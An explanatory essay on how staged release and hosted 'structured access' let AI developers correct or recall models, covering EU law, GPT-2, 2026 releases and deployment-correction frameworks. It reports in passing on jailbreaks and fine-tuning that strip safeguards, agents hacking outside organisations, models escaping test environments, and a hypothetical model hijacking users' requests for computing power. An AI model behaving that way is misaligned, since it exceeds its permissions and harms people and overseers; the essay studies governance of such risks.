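# Staged release and structured access as alternatives to recalling AI models

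## Ways of releasing an AI model, and what each allows a developer to take back

An AI developer may discover a serious fault in a model after releasing it. For example, users may find a phrasing that defeats the safeguards, or the model may prove better at writing malicious software than pre-launch tests suggested. What the developer can then undo depends largely on how it released the model. In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps, by size, audience or form of access, and looks for harm between steps. Under structured access, a term from the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, the developer lets people use a model but keeps control over how they use, modify and reproduce it.

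A developer's ability to take back a model depends largely on who has its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever has a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others offer a hosted model, which stays on servers that they or their cloud partners control. People use it through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, which can add abilities or remove safeguards. Users of a hosted model can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that as a service.

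The terms for correcting a released model come from product safety. Recalling a model means taking it out of use among people who already have it, by retrieving or disabling their copies, while withdrawing it means no longer offering it. Withdrawing a hosted model has the same effect as recalling it, because users only ever had a connection to it. The developer of an open-weight model can quickly delete the download page, but every copy already made will keep working. A rollback, which replaces a faulty version with an earlier one, is a milder measure, but it also reaches only machines that the developer controls.

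### Recall and staged access in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market (European Commission, *Article 3*). Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 but left both definitions unchanged (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*, marked-up text).

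Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a developer that asks everyone who downloaded its weights to delete them has arguably carried out a recall, even if nobody complies. Both also apply to AI systems, while the Commission's recall power over general-purpose AI applies to models, the components on which others build systems. Article 3 does not define the recall of a model, so its meaning has to be inferred by analogy with the recall of a system.

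The European Commission's power is worded more softly than "recall" suggests. Under the provision on its *Article 93* page, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Before that, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue". If the provider of a model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most capable models, with effects across the EU market) then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. But the request is backed by fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

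The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them, by recall or other means, until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*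 (2026), Euronews questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. This matters for recall because a company can only recall a model that people outside it already have.

Staged access appears as an option in the EU's guidance. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. That chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) as part of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, gives eight examples of safety mitigations. The fourth is to stage access by restricting the API to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, or withholding the weights at first. A signatory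 can choose other mitigations from the list, provided that they suit the way it distributes the model. Signatories also commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model "as necessary" if they find its risks unacceptable, but the commitment does not specify how they would recall weights that others have copied.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments from July 2026, bans, among other things, AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against generating intimate images of people without their consent. When users get round the safeguards, the provider should take reasonable corrective measures, and a recital ties what is reasonable to the "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The law therefore seems to expect less correction from developers who release a model in a way that leaves them unable to correct it.

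### Six levels of access

Open and closed releases are the two ends of a range. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) divides this range into six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

A fully closed system stays inside the organisation that built it, and outsiders may not know it exists. Gradual or staged release comes next; Solaiman's example is OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which the company released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. With hosted access, people can type into an interface, such as the image generator Midjourney's, and get a result, but do little else. Cloud-based or API access allows more research and sometimes fine-tuning, while the developer can still track users and cap their rate of use. Models at the hosted and API levels are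 both hosted models in the sense used above. At the downloadable level, the developer releases the weights but withholds other parts, such as the training data. A fully open release includes everything, as with BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built.

Developers can also gate a model at the hosted, API and downloadable levels, meaning they choose who gets access. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloads, since an approved researcher can send the files to someone else.

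Five of the six levels describe a state in which a model can remain, but "staged" describes a process during which the model is always in one of the other five states. Solaiman partly acknowledges this by noting that GPT-2, which the paper classifies as a staged release, would today count as downloadable. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes guidance on deploying models, sensibly tells developers planning a phased rollout to select their current stage and return to the guidance as the release progresses. Whether a developer can recall a "staged" model therefore depends on which of the other states it is in at the time.

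Solaiman orders the levels by a trade-off in which more open systems are easier for outsiders to audit, but their risks are harder to control. Developers can therefore take a model back most easily at the levels where the fewest independent people can find its faults.

Solaiman also warns about concentrated power. Only a few companies have the data, computing power and commercial reach to build and deploy the strongest systems, and when they set the terms of access, they keep control of the important decisions. These companies are mostly in Western countries but operate their systems worldwide, and they can punish dissent. The concern also applies to correction, because a company that can switch off a dangerous model for everyone can also switch off a harmless one, or cut off a particular user, for its own reasons.

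### Available and accessible

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability, meaning whether the developer has released it, from its accessibility, meaning whether people can use it in practice. The paper divides accessibility into resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces and tools) and utility (for instance, whether the model works in a user's language).

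Their costing of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, shows how much obtaining a model's weights can differ from being able to use the model. Anyone could download it, but running it locally took at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors with the weights stored at reduced precision, and twelve at the original precision with the longest inputs. At about $25,000 per processor, that meant $200,000 to $300,000 before the cost of servers. ChatGPT's weights have never been available, yet anyone who can type can use it. In a talk on the same argument, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) gave the example of an attacker who worked on a plan with ChatGPT before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025.

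A large open-weight model with a fault is at first dangerous only in the hands of people who can afford to run it, which may give the developer some time. But this is a weak barrier, because users can rent processors by the hour and developers also publish distilled versions, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. The smallest that Solaiman and colleagues mention runs on a personal computer. They also count keeping the same version, without depending on anyone else, among the benefits of running a model locally. This is useful to a hospital or a laboratory, but it also makes a recall impossible.

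### A fault on day 30

Suppose a developer learns, 30 days after releasing a model, that a short string of text makes the model give competent help with attacks on power grids. The table shows the developer's position at each of Solaiman's levels.

| Level | Who can still run the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Its own staff (counting the 30 days from first internal use) | All use, if it keeps logs | Everything: it can retrain the model, roll it back or shelve it |
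| Gradual or staged | The people whom the current step has reached | As much as the current form of access allows | Whether and when the next step happens, plus whatever the current form of access allows |
| Hosted | All users, until the developer switches the model off | Prompts and outputs, if it keeps logs | The filters, the version and access itself, for everyone at once |
| Cloud or API | Customers and the users of their products, until the developer switches the model off | Requests to the API, but little of the products behind them | The filters, the version and access, including fine-tuned versions on its servers; a shutdown breaks customers' products |
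| Downloadable | Anyone with a copy, indefinitely | Perhaps a count of downloads, and no private use | The official download page and future versions |
| Fully open | Anyone with a copy, or with the means to train the model again | Perhaps a count of downloads, and no private use | The official download page and future versions; outsiders have the data and code to trace the fault themselves |

A developer's ability to take a model back drops sharply between API and downloadable access. With API access, the developer can end the exposure soon after deciding to, although it cannot recall what the model wrote for people in the first 30 days. Once the weights are out, the developer can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a fix works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. People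 exploiting the fault have the least reason to do so, and a public warning may alert more such people to it. The developer could also ask companies that host the model for others to take it down, which would affect casual users but not anyone running a private copy.

The staged row is the hardest to fill in because the answer depends on how the release is staged. If only a few hundred testers are using the model on the developer's servers, the developer can take back as much as with a hosted model, and far fewer people are exposed. If the developer is releasing by size and has already posted a small version for download, it can't take back that version or any fault in it. It can only hold back the larger versions until the fault is repaired.

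A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can take them back once they are public. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" and treat this as one of its defining features. The admission carries some weight because they work at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models, and at Concordia AI, a safety organisation that co-wrote the framework. When a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is, this is a reason to start with a closed release, which it can reverse. The developer must still decide how long to wait, since each month of delay postpones the benefits of openness that Tse and colleagues list, such as independent scrutiny, safety research that needs the weights themselves, and use in places where data must stay on site.

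Solaiman and Shevlane write about release. Solaiman comes closest to discussing recall, observing that a developer with a gated, hosted model keeps the right to revoke access. Treating staged release and structured access as alternatives to recall is an inference from their work, and it rests on two claims that need separate evidence. One is that gradual release makes recalls rarer, because faults come to light while few people have the model or while only a weaker version is out. The other is that hosted access makes a recall feasible when gradual release fails to catch a fault.

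Staged release and hosting offer separate protections, and a developer can use one without the other. If a staged release ends with the developer posting the weights, any fault that the earlier stages missed is permanent. A developer that opens a hosted model to everyone at once learns nothing beforehand but can still shut the model off. The case for staging depends on whether early stages have exposed faults that developers then fixed, and it weakens if the worst faults appear only at full scale. The case for hosting depends on whether the developer has the only copy, and on whether it will shut the model off when its customers depend on it.

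## The case for releasing in stages, from GPT-2 to 2026

OpenAI put staged release to the test in 2019 with GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers stored in its weights. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and released the full model in November. (Its early posts give slightly different counts for the three smaller versions.)

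### GPT-2 as an experiment

OpenAI had no schedule for releasing GPT-2 in stages when its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced in February that the company was withholding the full model. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment and introduced the term "staged release" in a May update. The update said that releasing in stages would give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each stage before the next.

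OpenAI knew from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and give the field time for discussion. What people did with that time is therefore a fairer measure of the experiment than whether OpenAI kept the model out of circulation.

Between releases, OpenAI watched how the public used the smaller versions of GPT-2 and shared the larger ones with outside researchers. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could misuse the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. OpenAI also published a non-commercial legal agreement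 that other organisations could use to share models. Model files shared with researchers can leak, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion later did during a research stage.

### What OpenAI learned between stages

The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported in November that the 355M version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774M version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

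The weakness of this reasoning is that each published stage makes the next easier to justify, so a developer can reach a high level of capability by steps that all look small. OpenAI compared the full model with the 774M version, which it had already published, and found a difference of 0.19 points. Measured against the 355M version, the difference was 0.84. The 774M version was the right baseline for estimating the added harm, since nobody could take it back. Tse and colleagues similarly warn that small increases in risk from successive open-weight models can compound even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

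Detecting machine-written text remained an unsolved problem. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in practice, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, which is too low. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind, it will flag 495 human-written articles and only 95 machine-written ones. At 99.9%, it would flag about 10 human-written articles and 100 machine-written ones.

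The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and found that it could produce synthetic propaganda for each. OpenAI published this result and a document describing the model's biases, then released the model anyway. The staged release revealed faults in GPT-2 but led to few corrections. OpenAI had already trained the full version in February, and it did not build a safer one in response to its partners' findings.

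OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. The lack of strong evidence does not show that the delay prevented any misuse. Criminals may have had little use for GPT-2, or they may have used it unnoticed, which is easy with downloaded weights. There is also no comparison case in which OpenAI published everything in February.

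### Replication

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had publicly released a full-size version. Researchers at Brown University then released one before OpenAI published its own. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling could reproduce many of the results. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover, rebuilt the training data from web pages linked on Reddit, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

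A full-size copy of GPT-2 was available to anyone for part of the autumn, and in November OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that the last pause prevented little, although the period was short and the copy was less well known than the original. OpenAI acknowledged that motivated groups could replicate unreleased language models. By November the delay was more useful as a demonstration than as a precaution. Others had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI said that month that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a full staged release.

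Outside researchers disagreed about whether staging GPT-2's release had been worthwhile. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging achieved little with a model so easy to copy but might set a precedent. There is some evidence that it did. As OpenAI noted, Hugging Face and the makers of Grover adopted similar approaches, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. Developers who hold back together can gain more time than one could alone, but only until a capable group decides to release its model.

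In all these cases the developer decided for itself when it had learned enough. A 2021 proposal would have given that decision to a neutral staged release board. The board could remove a conflict of interest, since a developer that wants to publish is a poor judge of whether a pause has been long enough, and it could hold several developers to the same schedule. But it would have little influence over a group that never submitted its model, and the people who replicated GPT-2 did not need anyone's permission.

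### Staging by audience

GPT-2's public stages differed in model size, while in 2026 Anthropic varied who could use a model. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said this was because of the large increase in capabilities. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

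The partners' main task was to look for flaws in the world's software before attackers had an equally capable model. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had contained a flaw for 27 years that let attackers crash machines remotely. Its maintainers fixed the flaw after Anthropic reported it. A stage like this can reduce the harm from a later release without changing the model, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been fixed. OpenAI had also wanted to give society time to prepare, but its partners mostly produced measurements, whereas Anthropic's could get flaws fixed.

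Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When they detect one related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Vetted partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted how quickly the company had moved from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

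It is uncertain how much Anthropic learned about the public release from the restricted stage. The partners had used an earlier model and, as trusted defenders, had little reason to attack the safeguards. Anthropic had planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, and it paid outsiders to attack Fable 5's classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic launched the model knowing this, and said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before they were widely used.

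Anthropic started with strict safeguards and loosened them later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that with Fable 5.1 in September, the company cut interventions on medical and biological questions by 85%, and hacking-related ones by roughly 60% for some users. Starting strict is sensible for a hosted model, because the developer can tighten the safeguards again if it loosens them too much. But customers push mainly for looser safeguards. The founder of one company told Axios that its users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

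### Staging by form of access

The Chinese developer Z.AI used another sequence for its model GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking…* (2026), Z.AI announced in mid-August 2026 that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On ExploitBench, a test of turning real flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for its predecessor. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not intended such a large jump.

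Accounts differ on the order in which Z.AI released GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, write that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, broader access and the API followed, and the weights came last. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and the API as available at launch. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI kept sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, which may explain the difference. The public may have had a restricted version from the start, and if so, the only later step for most users was the release of the weights.

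This sequence improves on GPT-2's because early users test the same model that the public will eventually download, not a weaker version, and the developer can still stop at any point before releasing the weights. However, some of the developer's improvements during the pause may not survive the release. Z.AI could train the model to refuse more malicious requests, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training once the weights are public.

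Repairs to other people's software last longer. Z.AI published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside the announcement, eWeek reports, but two weeks is a short time to fix that many. The delay may still matter as a precedent. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of a model's weights on safety grounds.

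It is also unclear how dangerous the final step was. In July the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, on 41 ExploitBench tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, while the most capable proprietary models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. But Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.AI's own tests, so its failures are weak evidence about what GLM-5.3 can do.

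### The US government as an early audience

In 2026 the US government became involved in some staged releases. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes both and argues that the result is licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, which gives developers a reason to treat its requests as more than voluntary.

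Like the staged release board, the government is an outside body with a say over timing, but it is not neutral, since it has its own interest in models that can find ways into other countries' computers. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the early access has exposed any faults.

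### How much a small stage can reveal

Even a carefully run stage may have too few users to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a fault affects each user independently with probability *p*. The chance that it affects nobody in a stage of *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for a fault that affects one user in 10,000.

| Users in the stage | Chance that the fault appears at least once | Average number of users affected |
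|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | about 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | about 95% | 3 |
| 50,000 | about 99% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 100 |

If a fault affects one in 10,000 users, a stage of 1,000 users will miss it about nine times out of ten. If the developer then opens the model to 100 million people, the fault will affect about 10,000 of them. A small stage limits harm while it lasts, but finding no faults in it is weak evidence that the next stage will be safe. When a fault has serious consequences, a stage of 1,000 users may be too small to reveal it, while a stage of 50,000 may expose too many people to it.

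The table also overstates the chance of discovering a fault, because users may not report the faults they encounter. If only one affected user in ten tells the developer, the chance of learning about a fault from 50,000 users falls from 99% to about 39%. The developer of a hosted model can search its logs for problems that users never reported. Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

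The assumption of independence also fails in three ways. Skilled testers who search for a fault may find it far sooner than ordinary users would, so a brief test by the UK's institute could reveal more than thousands of ordinary sessions. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, many people can use it the same day, and a fault that was rare during the early stage becomes common. If a fault matters only when a user means harm, adding more vetted partners may never reveal it, because the vetting is meant to keep such users out.

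## The case for keeping models on the developer's servers

Some faults will get past every early stage of a release, but a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still act on them after the public has access. The fullest argument for this arrangement is Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), a book chapter whose main example is GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. Instead, approved users sent requests to the model through a website or an API, and OpenAI reviewed the products that other companies wanted to build on it.

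Most discussion of responsible release at the time was about which research outputs developers should publish or withhold. Shevlane wanted developers to ask how people should be able to use a model, and to treat disclosure as one part of that question.

### Lending the tool and keeping the information

The argument starts from the fact that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a file of model weights, and a suitable computer can run it to write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can therefore share its work by handing over the file, or by letting people use the model while keeping the file on its own servers. Shevlane compares the second option to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

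A developer that hands over a model file can't take it back. This is serious because a technology's effects are hard to forecast and may change later, for instance when a complementary technology appears. Recipients can also pass the file on, as with gated downloads.

Shevlane argues that a developer can't avoid the two problems by publishing only the harmless part, because this kind of information has no harmless part. Selective disclosure works for facts, such as medical records, where a person can reveal one item and keep another private. But a model is closer to know-how, which serves good and bad ends alike. People who have enough of it to use the technology at all can use it for anything.

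Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. The Microsoft researchers who built it published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users could not get it to work, but others found substitute code online and had the full chatbot, including its offensive replies. Shevlane accepts that people determined enough to find the code may be more responsible on average, but considers this a very imprecise way to control use.

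The conclusion is that developers should let people use the tool without giving them the information behind it. The point about revocation is hard to dispute, but the claim about partial disclosure is less secure, because a developer can also control what a model learns before publishing it. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove hazardous material resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering separates good uses from bad ones more precisely than withholding a piece of code does, but it is still incomplete, since a user can look up the missing information and give it to the model.

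The release of GPT-2 was selective disclosure by Shevlane's standard, rather than structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news, and nothing stopped people from modifying them.

### Controls on use and on copying

Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls determine who can use a model, for what purpose and with which capabilities. A developer can build them into the software, by filtering outputs or training the model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, or into the developer's own procedures. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical texts from the training data, or vet users and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients. Vetting leaves the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes.

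OpenAI relied heavily on procedures to control how GPT-3 was used. It treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, including social media posts, case by case.

Modification and reproduction controls stop people from bypassing the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. At a minimum, the developer keeps the weights and training code private and protects its servers against theft.

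Both kinds of control are weaker when the model runs on a user's own machine. The developer can't monitor what the user does there or ban anyone who breaks the rules, so it has to rely mostly on controls in the software, which the user can attack in private for as long as they like. Shevlane describes several technical defences. One makes a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it. Another encrypts the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. A time-limited licence could allow a form of recall, because the software would stop working when the licence expired. Shevlane expected such methods to be less secure than hosting, but noted that some products need them, such as self-driving cars, which don't always have an internet connection.

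Later research supports Shevlane's caution. Tse and colleagues report that attackers have broken leading methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and that they did so by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Encryption and hardware locks have not yet been demonstrated on the largest models.

Users of a hosted model have no copy to modify. The developer can let them fine-tune it through an API and vet the changes, and can limit the number of queries to make distillation harder. These controls can fail. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning through an API can override a hosted model's safeguards. But the developer can delete a fine-tuned version that runs on its own servers.

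Shevlane's most important claim about recall is that a developer can change a hosted model's protections over time and revoke a capability that proves unsafe. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a blog post that summarises the chapter, connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become clear only once they are irreversible. The developer of a hosted model can wait for evidence of harm and still have time to withdraw the model or narrow what it does.

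### Correcting a hosted model after an incident

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) detail what a developer could do at that point. They drew on cybersecurity incident response and limited their framework to models whose developers control access. They consider most of the restrictions unenforceable for open models. The table lists their five types of correction and adds the disadvantages of each for customers.

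| Correction | Examples | What ordinary customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups; admit only an approved list | Nothing if the developer blocks only abusers; everything if they are not on the approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications | Speed and volume |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter outputs; shorten the text that the model can take in at once; stop fine-tuning | Particular functions, and products that depend on them |
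| Limits on use cases | Prohibit high-stakes applications; cut the model off from web browsing and other tools | Products in the restricted areas |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market; cut the power; destroy the model; bar its return until an independent review | Everything built on the model |

Developers can combine these measures. In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, making it practical for users to build long-running agents. Journalists then discover that a political group has used such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services.

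In another scenario, attackers with a leaked model break through a second company's filters faster than it can repair them. The company considers limiting the service to approved customers, but decides that the attackers could hack those accounts too, and shuts the model down completely.

Developers need to prepare if they are to respond quickly. O'Brien and colleagues advise them to decide in advance which threats they are looking for and what evidence should trigger a correction. They should also agree on fallbacks with customers who can't do without the service, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should allow for corrections, since a promise of minimum uptime could pressure a developer to restore a dangerous model. Any partner that holds a copy of the weights should also have to comply.

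The developer must also decide who can order a shutdown. In a third scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning to get more computing power, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the on-duty security team shuts the model down because the company's plan already gives that person the authority.

Even a well-prepared company may hesitate to correct a model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a correction can break customers' products, damage the company's reputation and send business to its competitors. It may also expose the company to legal claims if its contracts don't provide for corrections. A cautious company may take these losses while less careful rivals carry on, or it may expect open models to reach the same capabilities soon, which would make its sacrifice pointless.

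These pressures grow as more customers depend on a model. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few products relied on either by then, and worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many products use. Hosting therefore keeps a model technically easy to correct, but correcting it is commercially easy only soon after release. Narrower measures help because a company has less reason to delay if it can fix a problem by filtering one type of output instead of shutting the model down.

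### The objection that hosting concentrates power

Hosting leaves users dependent on the developer, which adds to the concentration of power that Solaiman warned about. This objection is strongest when it comes to correcting faults, because the developer decides who can look for them and how closely. Some faults will remain because the people who might have found them never had enough access, and outsiders may be unable to check the developer's claim that it has fixed the others.

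Tse and colleagues group the benefits of open weights under four headings. The first is transparency and oversight. Outsiders can compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour, and testers can attack the model with the tools real attackers would use. The second is research, since some work on how models function internally requires the weights.

The other two are wider adoption and a broader distribution of power. Security teams can run an open model on their own systems while responding to an attack, without relying on a supplier. Communities can adapt one to a language that commercial developers neglect. New companies can compete without training a large model from scratch, and more countries gain influence over how people develop, evaluate and govern AI.

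Z.AI has a commercial interest in this case, but in the framework Tse and colleagues acknowledge that open weights improve safety only if outsiders have the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Researchers also need the training data and code, not just the weights, to reproduce the training.

### Shevlane's replies

Shevlane doubts that open release distributes as much power as people assume, drawing on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedom and power. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no power over how others use it. If democratising AI means giving people a collective say in its design and deployment, open release works against that, because nobody can enforce common rules on everyone who has a copy.

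Shevlane's reply is a good answer to the claim that open weights are democratic, but it doesn't answer the complaint about dependence. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model wants to be sure that nobody can switch it off, and doesn't need power over other users. Hohfeld called that kind of protection an immunity, and Shevlane's reply doesn't cover it. A developer that hosts the model can't fully provide this immunity without giving up the ability to recall the model. Fallbacks reduce the harm of losing the service, but the customer still depends on the developer.

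Shevlane also questions whether wide availability makes power more equal. Handcuffs mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them, however many other people own a pair. Similarly, an employee can't decide to use AI surveillance software on the boss. These examples are convincing for technologies that depend on existing authority, but less so for a small organisation that wants to find flaws in its own software or for speakers of a neglected language, because neither needs authority over anyone to benefit. Shevlane accepts that the issue is complex and needs more discussion.

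The most promising reply is that developers do not have to make the access decisions themselves. Governments or independent bodies could set standards for who gets which capabilities, and governments could require developers to give outside researchers access. A central repository could host models from many developers and apply consistent rules. Researchers could send the developer their code for analysing a model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results without releasing the weights.

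Such arrangements would address much of the objection about accountability and some of the one about scrutiny, though the remote analyses would still depend on the honesty of the company being examined. Shevlane was also describing what could be done. In the 2026 releases discussed above, Anthropic and Z.AI still chose their own vetted partners.

Shevlane suggests that developers could use structured access to keep AI from governments that want it for political repression. Developers couldn't restrain a government this way if that government made the access decisions itself. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War, previously the Department of Defense, came into conflict over who should set the limits.

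### The supply-chain ruling

Anthropic's terms prohibited the Department of War from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". These were use controls in Shevlane's sense, applied to a government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

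Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one.

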